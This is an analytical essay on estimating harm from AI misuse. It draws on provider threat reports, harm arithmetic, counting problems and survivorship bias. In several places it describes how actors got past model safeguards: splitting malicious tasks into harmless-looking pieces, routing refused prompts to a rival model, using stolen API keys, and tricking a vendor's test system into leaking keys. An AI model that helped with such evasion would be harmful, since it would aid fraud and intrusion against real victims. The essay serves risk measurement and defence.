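# Estimating real-world harm from observed attempts to misuse AI

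## What does it mean to estimate harm from attempted misuse?

Estimating harm from attempted misuse of AI means using records of what people tried to do with an AI model to infer what damage followed and how much of that damage AI added. Most of the records come from providers, the companies that run AI models and can see how people use them. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports describing some of the misuse they have found and acted against. These reports cover fraud, hacking, propaganda, surveillance and weapons work, and they contain far more detail about what people asked a model to do than about what happened to anyone afterwards.

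OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) shows why harm from attempted misuse is hard to estimate. The company banned a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely run from Cambodia, whose users were working investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. OpenAI says the full losses are unknown. Based on the scammers' messages, the operation may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some conversations mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but the company could not verify these losses. A reader trying to estimate the total therefore has a rough count of targets and a rough size for some of the losses, but no information on how many targets paid.

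### From request to loss

Six steps lie between a typed request and a lost dollar. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another Cambodian romance scam, which the company named "Date Bait", in enough detail to follow all of them:

1. Request: a scammer asks ChatGPT for advertising copy for an invented dating service.
2. Answer or refusal: the model writes the copy, or declines to.
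3. Use of the answer: the scammers run the copy as paid social media ads aimed at Indonesian men.
4. Act against a real target: a man follows the ad, flirts with a chatbot posing as a receptionist, and moves to the messaging app Telegram, where a "mentor" presses him to pay for a series of tasks.
5. Completion: he sends money.
6. Loss: the demands grow until he has paid as much as he can, and the scammers block him.

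An attempt is any use of a model to try to carry out a harmful act, from the first step onward and whether or not the act succeeds. An attempt is completed when the actor carries out the act against a real target. A fraud is complete when a victim pays, and a hack might be complete when the intruder gets in. Harm is the resulting loss, measured in a unit that suits the crime, such as dollars, stolen records, or lives.

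The provider sees the full request and answer because both pass through its systems. What it learns about later events depends largely on what the threat actor (the person or group trying to cause the harm) tells the model. The Date Bait scammers shared a good deal, and had ChatGPT write daily reports giving each target a "kill" value, their guess at how much a final demand could extract. From such inputs OpenAI inferred that they may have been talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but it couldn't check this, and scam workers reporting to a supervisor have a reason to inflate those figures. OpenAI also describes the operation as likely defrauding hundreds of *victims* a month. This is a stronger claim than hundreds of targets, since it means that people were actually defrauded, which a provider can't easily see.

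How much a provider can observe of the results of misuse varies from case to case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude, Anthropic's model, played most of the supposed singles. Because Claude was talking to the targets, Anthropic could count at least 25,000 of them in two weeks of April 2026. But users paid in coins bought inside the apps, and the report has no figure for what they spent. In another case, a cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic learned how a test firing had gone because the cell came back within hours to ask why the test had apparently failed, and the cell would have had less reason to return after a success.

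Misuse can continue after a provider refuses a request or bans a user. One developer in Anthropic's report ran a platform for virologists and built in a fallback that sent a competitor's model the prompts Claude would refuse. Disruption, meaning a provider's action (usually a ban) that cuts a threat actor off from its model, can also come too late. A consultant used Claude to engineer a mass surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. Because the finished system ran on local machines with a local model, the ban ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not shut down the platform.

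### The arithmetic

The basic identity is short:

harm = N × c × L

Harm from attempted misuse can be estimated as N × c × L, where N is the number of attempts in some period, c is the share of those attempts that are completed (the completion rate), and L is the average loss per completion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the same form, multiplying how often a chain of events starts by the probability that it runs to the end and by the damage if it does. For deliberate misuse, it splits N into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes in a year, because AI might draw in new offenders and let existing ones work faster.

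The identity is true by definition if all three terms describe the same attempts, but in practice they often won't. If Date Bait counts as one attempt by one network, c is 1 (assuming anyone paid) and L is everything the network took from all its victims. If each target counts as an attempt, N is in the hundreds or more, c is some unknown fraction, and L is what one victim lost. Either count works, but a completion rate from one can't be multiplied by an N from the other. Published definitions of an attempt differ widely. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) counts a misuse attempt only when a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, whereas a provider's filters can flag a single prompt.

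For the Cambodian network described at the start, suppose "hundreds" of targets means 200 to 900, "thousands" of dollars means $2,000 to $9,000 per victim, and the completion rate, for which there is no evidence, is between 1% and 50%. The total loss is then between $4,000 and about $4 million, and most of that thousandfold spread comes from the completion rate. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) propose that analysts abstain when a plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, and they treat the abstention as a finding in its own right. By that standard, an analyst with only the published evidence should not give an estimate for this network.

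To isolate what AI added, the identity has to appear twice:

attributable harm = N₁ × c₁ × L₁ − N₀ × c₀ × L₀

The subscript 1 marks the world as it is, with AI available, and the subscript 0 marks the same period and kind of crime in a world without AI. Attributable harm is harm that occurred but would not have occurred without AI. N₀ is the number of attempts people would have made had AI not existed, including attempts by many who now use it. It therefore differs from the number of attempts made without AI today. Nobody can observe N₀, so Murray and colleagues estimate their no-AI baseline from historical rates, case studies and expert review.

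AI can change any of the three terms. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) separate these effects in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a companion study of nine kinds of cyberattack: volume uplift (more attacks, so a larger N), efficacy uplift (a larger c) and target uplift (the ability to attack bigger and better defended victims, which mainly affects L). Their models suggested that no one factor dominated, though they advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. Clymer and colleagues use a simpler version in which the AI assistant changes only the chance of success, while the number of attempts and the damage per success stay fixed. This reduces the formula to N × L × (c₁ − c₀). That seems reasonable for a lone novice attempting something very hard. It fits scams poorly, because an obvious benefit of AI there is that one worker can keep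 up conversations with more people in more languages, which increases the number of attempts.

The two groups also mean different things by "without". Murray's group means that attackers make little or no use of AI, while Clymer's means that one particular assistant was never deployed. A provider evaluating its own safeguards is probably asking the second, narrower question. The answers can differ widely when an actor who loses access to one model can switch to another.

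Uplift is what AI adds to an actor's ability to cause harm, beyond what the same actor could do with the best alternative. Anthropic defines the word both as a capability boost and as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". But AI can increase capability without increasing harm. The Yemeni cell got real engineering help, yet Anthropic has no evidence that it ever fielded a working weapon. It is therefore best to use "uplift" for the added ability and "attributable harm" for the damage that results from it.

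### Why more attempts need not mean more harm

Readers of threat reports can easily mistake observed attempts for harm that occurred, and that harm for attributable harm. Observed attempts are only the part of all attempts (N) that someone detected, and that part may differ systematically from the rest (selection bias). Mengesha and colleagues point out that any raw count of AI incidents depends on how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use does harm. A provider that hires more investigators will probably ban more scammers in a year even if the amount of scamming hasn't changed.

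Ransomware attempts, in which criminals lock up or steal a victim's data and demand payment, rose in 2025 while losses fell, at least as measured by ransom payments. Claimed attacks rose by about 50%, yet payments fell by about 8%, to roughly $820 million, according to data from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis in The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*. If an attack counts as completed only when the victim pays, a lower completion rate explains most of the difference. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that 28.8% of victims paid, down from 63.8% the year before, while the median payment rose 368% to nearly $60,000.

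Those figures also show why L has to be a mean rather than a median. If the payment rates apply to the claimed attacks, then about a third fewer victims paid, and the average payment must have risen by only about 36% to give the reported total. Someone who put the change in the median into the identity would have wrongly concluded that ransom revenue tripled.

An estimate of harm also has to cover the right losses. Red Sky Alliance, summarising the same Chainalysis release, reports that disruption and economic damage increased in 2025 even as ransom revenue fell. A company that refuses to pay may still lose weeks of business. Whether harm fell therefore depends on whether it includes only ransoms or everything the victims lost.

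Attributable harm also doesn't always track the number of attempts. In early 2026 OpenAI reported banning a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused, but status reports that the user later had ChatGPT edit suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The request counts as an observed attempt, but ChatGPT's planning contributed nothing to whatever harm the campaign did. The wider effort also used locally run Chinese models, so the harm attributable to AI in general may not be zero. If a provider caught many more users like this one in a year and far fewer like the dating-app studio, whose AI personas sent some 2.36 million messages in two weeks, observed attempts would rise while attributable harm could well fall.

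Much reported misuse falls between those two. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes hackers and a scam network who used the model to carry out their existing routines faster and with fewer errors. The added harm depends on what they do with the time they save.

A report that criminals are using an AI tool is weak evidence of added harm, as the record on phishing shows. Phishing is the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) noted that model developers had reported criminals using their tools for phishing, yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. A separate industry count dropped suddenly that year, when a free web-domain service shut down. They took this as a hint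 that writing the email had never been what limited phishing, but allowed that criminals might just have been slow to adopt the tools. These figures are a poor guide to the effects of 2026 models.

### Who needs the estimate

AI providers need to estimate harm to decide what to block. If they overestimate it, they refuse or ban people doing legitimate work, because scammers' most ordinary requests, such as translating a message, look just like everyone else's. Clymer and colleagues warn that overcautious risk estimates amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. If providers underestimate the harm, they let scammers keep using the service to take people's savings.

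Insurers price cover on expected annual loss, the unit Murray's group uses for its cyber results. If the estimate is too low, insurers won't have enough money to pay claims, and if it is too high, they price out firms that ought to be insured. For the public, errors mostly lead to misplaced suspicion or trust. People who overestimate AI fraud start to distrust genuine calls from their bank, while people who underestimate it pay scammers posing as the bank.

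Governments may have the most to lose, since they can spend years regulating the wrong step. Rules about chatbots will do less than hoped against a scam whose bottleneck is advertising or payment, but if AI really is multiplying the number of victims, more people will be harmed while governments wait for proof. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that the modelling of AI-enabled risks rests on only a small number of publications, and Murray and colleagues say that such models are hard to check because data on realised harm is scarce. Reporting laws add little public data. Mengesha and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act makes certain providers report serious incidents to the authorities but does not require anyone to publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of developers and the gravest events, also without public disclosure, and New York's, which takes effect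 in 2027, is similar. As of May 2026 no other jurisdiction required reports of AI incidents, so outsiders rely heavily on what the companies choose to publish.

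## What do AI companies observe, and what do they publish?

A case of misuse goes through several stages inside a company before any outsider reads about it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's team first detects suspicious activity and investigates it, then identifies who is behind it where the evidence allows, bans the accounts, improves the company's safeguards, and shares what it learned with governments, partners and sometimes the public. OpenAI's reports describe much the same process.

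### From a flag to a ban

Detection usually starts with classifiers, automated filters that check requests and answers for signs of prohibited use. In May 2026 a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily, and Anthropic's investigators traced the request to the virologists' platform mentioned earlier. But classifiers can only infer purpose from text. On the dating apps, no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. A procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to get round European export controls sent price enquiries and supplier lookups that each looked routine. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian actor who was building phishing pages, but the safeguards did less well once the actor broke the job into small, harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI calls such cases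 the "gray zone", and looks for patterns in an actor's behaviour instead of judging single messages.

Other cases start with a tip. Anthropic learned about a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, and about a network of fake grassroots accounts in Kenya from OpenAI.

Investigators then read through the activity, which includes prompts, answers, uploaded files and, when the model works as an agent (carrying out a task through a series of its own actions), the commands it ran and their results. Threat actors also reveal a lot about themselves. Anthropic reports that staff of three Iranian propaganda bodies used foreign phone numbers to conceal themselves but repeatedly named their own institutions in conversation. Investigators still can't see much of the work. OpenAI finds that threat actors typically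 combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different companies' models at different stages. Some services keep no record of prompts, and the virologists' platform used one to hide its content.

Companies are less consistently able to identify who is behind the misuse. Anthropic linked one influence operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence, but had only low confidence that a recruiter of Uyghur informants in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. OpenAI banned a group of Korean-language accounts whose behavior matched published descriptions of North Korean hackers, but said it could not make the attribution itself. Even when a company identifies the operator, it may not learn who the customer is. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm who was paying for the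 articles.

Stolen credentials make attribution even harder. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model, with the use billed to that customer. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, so the attack traffic was mixed with traffic from the keys' real owners.

After banning an actor, a provider also can no longer see what they do. The operator of the virologists' platform got back in within days, and Anthropic knows this only because it caught the operator again. If an actor moves to another company's model, the first company has no record of what they do there. Anthropic published enough detail about an operation on Claude for OpenAI to link it to the people behind "A2Z", an influence operation OpenAI had banned in 2024.

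A provider has the best chance of learning whether misuse caused harm when it shares its findings with the organizations affected, since a bank or a hacked company knows its own losses. OpenAI argued in February 2025 that AI companies' findings are most valuable when they reach hosting firms, social media platforms and independent researchers. Providers share indicators such as web domains and account names, and in at least one case below, Anthropic also dealt with the victims. The published reports include very little of what these partners may have told the providers in return.

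### The reports as data

Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven harm areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (covertly training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic says that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The report includes nine influence operations, six weapons cases, five biology cases and one fraud network, but these counts reflect Anthropic's selection and don't show how common each kind of misuse is.

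The biology chapter comes closest to a systematic count. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the search covered a defined period and population, someone could repeat it a year later and compare the results, which isn't possible with the case studies.

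OpenAI's October 2025 report contains seven case studies and gives a total of more than 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. The company must have some estimate of how much scamming happens on ChatGPT to calculate that ratio, but it published only the ratio.

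The February 2026 report also has seven named operations: two scams, four influence operations, and one set of probably Chinese accounts that collected information on Americans and drafted approaches to US officials and policy analysts. Three of the October cases were labeled "cyber operation", but none of the February cases were. This difference doesn't show that hackers stopped using ChatGPT over the winter, so the two reports can't be treated as a time series.

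Both reports describe most of their cases under the headings actor, behavior, completions and impact. "Completions" means the text and code that the model produced, so a case can list many completions even if the actor never completed a crime.

Since then OpenAI has published shorter reports on one or two operations at a time. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. In August OpenAI reported on the Cambodian scam network described at the start of the previous section, which TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* places in the border town of Poipet. Later that month, OpenAI published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), about a supposed think tank in Israel. That report puts AI activity and non-AI activity under separate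 headings, which makes it easier than in earlier reports to work out what AI contributed.

The separation matters because the AI part can be the smaller one. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian-run research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published appeared to be original work by local employees, who apparently did not know who they were working for.

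Google and Microsoft also run the email services, browsers and operating systems that attackers target, so they can observe misuse where it reaches its targets. Anthropic cites a Google threat tracker from early 2026 on distillation attacks, and a July 2026 Microsoft report on a method of stealing data and delivering malware, which Microsoft named CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic had observed an actor using Claude for the same method. When one company sees how an attacker uses AI and another sees the attack on the target, they can establish far more together than either can alone, but paired reports like these are rare.

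The reporting laws mentioned earlier set very different thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Roughly, misuse counts as a critical safety incident only if the model contributed materially to a single event that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did more than $1 billion of damage to property.

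The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold for reporting than California's law. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must notify the EU's AI Office of serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers would probably not have to report the large data thefts described below under California's law, and it is arguable whether they would under the EU's. Neither law requires providers to report how many attempts they saw or refused, or how many led to bans.

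### Requests, accounts, actors, operations, victims

Threat reports count at least five different things, and the counts bear no fixed relation to one another. These cases all come from Anthropic's September report:

| Case | Accounts | Who was behind them | Another measure of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance platform in Mali | 1 | One consultant | About 25 million SIM cards covered |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | 29 | One person | At least 300 false stories |
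| Resale relay used for a poxvirus grant application | 1 | More than a dozen unrelated customers | Tens of thousands of messages within days |
| Domestic surveillance in Iran | 16 | Two linked units | 6,388 people profiled in a year, by the actors' own claim |
| Distillation by Alibaba | More than 3,500 at the peak | One company | Over 151 million exchanges in May to July 2026 |

The number of accounts in a case doesn't measure its harm. Alibaba's copying of Claude involved thousands of times as many accounts as the system that monitors Mali's phone users. Some banned accounts weren't used for harm. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a Russian team building a drone swarm, but eight of them were used only for ordinary freelance work.

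Operations are no more consistent as a unit of counting. Anthropic labels each threat actor it tracks with a GTG ("Generative Threat Group") number, but one number can cover three separate Iranian institutions or several loosely connected gangs. OpenAI counts "networks", and it has republished at least one case from its October 2025 report as a separate page, *Cyber Operation* (2025), so anyone who tallies pages will count that case twice.

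The same victim can also appear in more than one report. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) lists the Chinese dissident Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", as a target of harassment and notes that an earlier OpenAI report had already named him. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese police unit monitoring his account. Adding up the targets in those reports would count him three times.

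Ban totals can't be compared between companies because they depend on how easily a person can open new accounts, whether the company bans accounts singly or by network, and what its rules prohibit. Anthropic, for example, doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran and bans people for using it from there, so its total will include both missile engineers and people who broke only the location rule. A company with twice the bans may have twice the misuse, better detection, stricter rules, or one person who keeps opening new accounts with fake email addresses.

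### Grading the evidence of outcome

The reports also mix very different kinds of evidence about what happened after the model answered. It helps to sort that evidence into five grades, from weakest to strongest:

- **Intention.** The actor asks for something harmful or describes a plan. Even this can be unclear. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.
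- **The actor's own claim of success.** A firm selling an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia had dashboards that recorded millions of views and likes for one official. The firm's own software produced the figures, and the firm had a product to sell.
- **Activity inside the session.** The model runs a command on a victim's system and data comes back. The provider can watch the break-in, but not what the thief does with the data afterwards.
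- **A match with material found elsewhere.** Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that was identical to text Claude had written. This proves that the output left the platform, and says little about whether it changed anyone's mind.
- **Confirmation by a victim or third party.** OpenAI banned a network, very likely in Cambodia, that posed as law firms recovering money for people whom other scammers had already robbed. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued public warnings about the same scam.

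The ordering is rough, because each grade applies to one step of a crime and a single case usually has several steps. In the law-firm scam, the FBI's warning confirms that the fraud was real and particularly targeted the elderly, but the amounts lost, thousands of dollars for some victims, still come from the scammers' own messages. Anthropic reports as fact that another group, GTG-50020, stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one company. The figure of $1.5 million to $2.5 million in that case is only what the group hoped to get for the data.

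Neither company grades its statements this way, so readers have to infer the grade from the verbs. "Exfiltrated", "accessed", "targeted" and "claimed" describe four different situations but sometimes appear within a few lines of each other. Three of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report show why the differences matter.

**GTG-20006** is a Russian-speaking espionage actor. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The actor used Claude to automate most of its routine work. One workflow registered web domains and set up the servers for phishing emails. Another checked whether security products had begun to detect the actor's malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until they no longer detected it.

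The actor copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. It took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government's technology authority. Most of this is probably session evidence, since Claude ran some of the commands on victims' systems and sorted the stolen data, but Anthropic doesn't state the basis for each item. Microsoft's CaptiveCrunch report provides outside support for one part of the account, the hijacking of hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices.

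Other parts of the report are weaker. Its figure of more than 20 targeted organisations combines those the actor attacked with those it only scouted or named in its plans. The report describes at least two former senior Ukrainian officials as "targeted" through their WhatsApp accounts, which leaves open whether the actor got their messages. The largest harm in the case may come from the drone designs, but nobody outside Russia can say how useful they were to the people who received them.

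**GTG-50014** covers several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The thieves took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company into paying a ransom. A break-in at a software company yielded data from about 200 of its customers, and another break-in reached thousands. They also accessed airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, but this access doesn't establish that they took the records.

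The thieves also made claims that remain unconfirmed. They said they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in people's homes, and one said he had collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies he was also extorting. The report doesn't record whether any victim paid a ransom or how much fraud followed from the stolen cards. The case therefore provides no figure for L, the average loss in the identity from the previous section, even though it involved some of the largest observed thefts. One loss should be measurable, because the attackers worked for about three weeks using an AI key stolen from a victim, and the company that billed for the key presumably knows the exact cost.

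GTG-10007 was a Chinese-speaking espionage team, probably based in Changsha, and at least two of its operators were undergraduates. They targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic reports three successes: the team extracted hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. The retailer is hard to count as a loss because the team showed that it could alter the systems, but there is no report that it did any damage.

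The team also had Claude searching security products for unknown flaws around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. The team confirmed several flaws in a major security product, but only in its own laboratory. It also tried to break into government equipment of the kinds it had been studying, but the report does not give the outcome. Anthropic states that the operators limited their hands-on work to victims inside China, which is hard to reconcile with the records from Southeast Asia unless an automated workflow fetched them. The three known successes among fifty targets are a minimum, so they are a poor basis for a completion rate.

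### Does misuse mostly come to nothing?

People often summarize the threat reports as showing that AI misuse consists of attempts with little effect. Considerable evidence supports this for influence operations. Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement, and OpenAI thinks the fake think tank reached relatively small audiences. State broadcasters backed the main exceptions, which a later section covers.

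For hacking, the usual support is OpenAI's October 2025 report. The hackers in it were speeding up existing routines, and OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had given them new tactics or novel offensive abilities. One group of Chinese-speaking hackers mainly wanted help with polishing phishing emails and fixing code. But hackers can still do harm with familiar methods, and OpenAI wrote that it could not verify anything a Russian-speaking malware developer in the same report did off the platform. People who cite the report seem to have taken the lack of new abilities to mean that there was little harm.

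Anthropic's 2026 cases include completed thefts carried out with old methods, so "attempts with little effect" is not accurate as a general description of misuse. The company describes stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and says that no operation depended on an entirely novel technique. This slightly understates the novelty, since the French-speaking hacktivist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress. AI let one person do more work. The hacktivist, working alone, got inside at least 14 of 42 tracked organisations. In one of the ShinyHunters break-ins, the attackers went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

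Anthropic picked these cases because they were striking, and neither company publishes how many attempts failed, so we can't tell from them how often misuse succeeds. ShinyHunters was also stealing from large companies before it had much help from AI, so although its thefts are completed harm, not all of that harm can be attributed to AI.

The two companies' findings also differ partly because the companies could see different things. The Russian-speaking malware developer in OpenAI's 2025 report asked ChatGPT for pieces of code, including code for reading cryptocurrency wallets, then presumably assembled and ran them somewhere else. OpenAI had no direct way of finding out whether the code emptied any wallets. In the 2026 cases, Claude was often working inside the victim's network, so Anthropic could see the theft as it happened. That difference alone would put more completed crimes on record,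 even if the real number had stayed the same.

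## Which misuse is missing from the companies' records?

A case of misuse appears in a company's threat report only if it involves that company's model and the company detects it, learns enough to describe it, and chooses to publish it. Each of these four filters removes real cases, which makes total harm look smaller. A filter can also make the average case look more harmful than it is, by removing mostly feeble attempts, or less harmful, by removing mostly capable actors.

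| Filter | Main cases lost | Total harm looks | Harm per case looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On this company's model | Users of private or rival models | Smaller | Probably smaller |
| Detected | Careful actors, and people who gave up early | Smaller | Probably smaller |
| Known in enough detail | Short or thinly recorded activity | Smaller | Larger |
| Chosen for publication | Routine cases | Smaller | Larger |

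### Misuse on other models and other people's accounts

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it privately. The surveillance platform in Mali ran on a local model, and the Chinese campaign against the Japanese prime minister used several. Outsiders know about both because the same people also used Claude or ChatGPT. An actor who uses only locally run models leaves nothing in any AI company's records. Anthropic notes that free attack frameworks such as PentAGI now give anyone who downloads them much of the automation it first documented in a suspected state-sponsored campaign in November 2025. Someone who paired such a framework with a local model could run a whole attack without any AI company seeing it.

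Running a model privately takes some skill and money, so people who do it may well cause more harm per attempt than the people companies catch. A weaker local model may also help them less, in which case AI accounts for less of that harm. These differences matter when someone uses Anthropic's record to describe AI misuse in general, but not when they only want to know what people did with Claude.

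Other actors spread their work over several models. The French-speaking hacktivist from the previous section had AI agents check findings that came from different models. GTG-50020, the group that stole 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, later tricked an AI vendor's automated test system into exposing keys for several providers' models. When actors split a job like this, each provider may see only a harmless-looking piece and miss the attempt. If two providers notice it, both may report it, and the same attempt is then counted twice.

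Stolen keys cause a different error, because the attacker's activity appears to come from a paying customer. The provider may miss the attack, or it may spot the attack and cut off the customer, in which case its records attribute a real attempt to the wrong person.

Even users can be wrong about which model they used. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, sold cheap access to "Claude" that secretly sent customers' requests to another model while stealing their Anthropic credentials. If any of those customers were criminals, they could have honestly told the police that they used Claude, but Anthropic would have no record of the work they did through the service.

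### Detection, detail and publication

Actors who divide a job into innocent-looking steps are more likely to escape detection, and they are probably also better than average at crime. People who ask for a phishing page, get a refusal and never return may also be missing from the records, because they may not generate enough activity for a ban. Missing the careful actors matters more for an estimate of harm, since people who give up after one refusal do very little damage with the model.

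An absence of detections is hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and says their safeguards greatly limit harmful use. The result could mean that the safeguards worked, or that the few people who got past them hid their activity well.

The number of detections also depends on what the company decides to look for. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) built an index of AI incidents to see whether AI was becoming more reliable. They used news reports, lawsuits and the companies' own counts of bans and removals, and they warn that the companies' criteria can change over time. They had to leave out one clean-up from 2024, when OpenAI dropped a feature that made shared chats discoverable and removed the links in bulk. Those removals made up more than 80% of the moderation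 actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year.

A detected case may still contain too little detail to analyse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The researchers chose these from a larger set of such bans because they had enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques. That rule favours long sessions over short ones, and people who had the model run commands over people who only asked for a piece of code. Actors who put in more work probably do more harm, so the selected cases will tend to look worse than the typical ban.

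Publication skews the record in the same direction, at least when a company picks its most notable cases, as Anthropic says it did for its September report. The 832-account study is valuable partly because the researchers chose accounts for their detail, not their novelty, so its sample should be closer to ordinary misuse than the case studies are.

### People who don't belong in the record

Some banned users have done nothing wrong. A student practising on a deliberately vulnerable machine sends many of the same requests as a criminal, and so does a penetration tester hired by a company to break into its own network. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program that lets defenders keep using its models for such work, but a filter can still mistake testers outside the program for attackers. Testers and criminals also overlap. The ShinyHunters thief who claimed bug-reporting rewards from companies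 they were extorting may have looked like a legitimate tester in some sessions.

A user can also end up in the data without meaning any harm. Guru and colleagues rate accounts with a risk score that doesn't require malicious intent. Their example is an inexperienced user who accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself while experimenting with a coding tool. It makes sense for a safety team to flag this, but the user wasn't trying to hurt anyone.

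False positives make the number of attempts too large and the completion rate too low, because a student mistaken for a criminal, for example, has no victim. If both figures come from the same record, these errors cancel when the figures are multiplied to estimate completed crimes. If an analyst instead takes the number of attempts from a company's ban count and the completion rate from police files, the errors do not cancel and the estimate will be too high.

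### Wald and the missing planes

Survivorship bias is the error of treating cases that passed some test, such as surviving, as representative of all cases. The usual example is the wartime work of Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group. In the popular version, the US military wanted to add armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes, and Wald told them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit in the engines weren't coming back.

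In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found little evidence for the dramatic parts of the story. Wald's memoranda are dry and technical, and contain no advice on where to put armour. Casselman later softened this verdict in a postscript. W. Allen Wallis, who had worked with Wald, had written that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald devised his methods because returning planes under-represent hits on vulnerable parts.

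Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, works through a hypothetical raid by 400 planes. Of these, 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Wald assumes enemy fire brought down the 41 missing planes, so 160 planes were hit in total.

Let q be the chance that a plane survives a single hit, and suppose each hit is as dangerous as the last. A plane with two hits then returns with probability q², so the 29 planes that came back with two hits stand for 29/q² planes that took two hits. Adding up all the planes that were hit gives

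68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

and q comes out at about 0.85. An average hit therefore brings down a plane 15% of the time.

Wald then looks at where the hits are. The engines make up 26.9% of the plane's surface, so if bullets land evenly they should take 26.9% of the hits. On the returning planes they have only 19.3%. The missing engine hits are on the planes that didn't return. The chance of surviving an engine hit is

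0.85 × 0.193 / 0.269 = 0.61

so an engine hit brings down the plane 39% of the time. The fuselage has the most holes of any part, 38.6% of them on 34.6% of the surface, and a hit there is fatal only 5% of the time.

This works because Wald knew how many planes had set out and could reasonably assume where hits would fall if no planes were lost. He could not have learned either from the damaged planes. But a provider does not know how many people set out to misuse its model, or how skill is distributed among them.

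A provider is also less like Wald than like the anti-aircraft gunners, who could examine the planes they shot down but not the ones that got through. It can study only the actors it catches, so what banned actors have in common may be what got them caught. For example, the Iranian propagandists who revealed their employers to Claude don't show that propagandists are usually careless, because careful ones would be much harder to find.

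### Two records with opposite gaps

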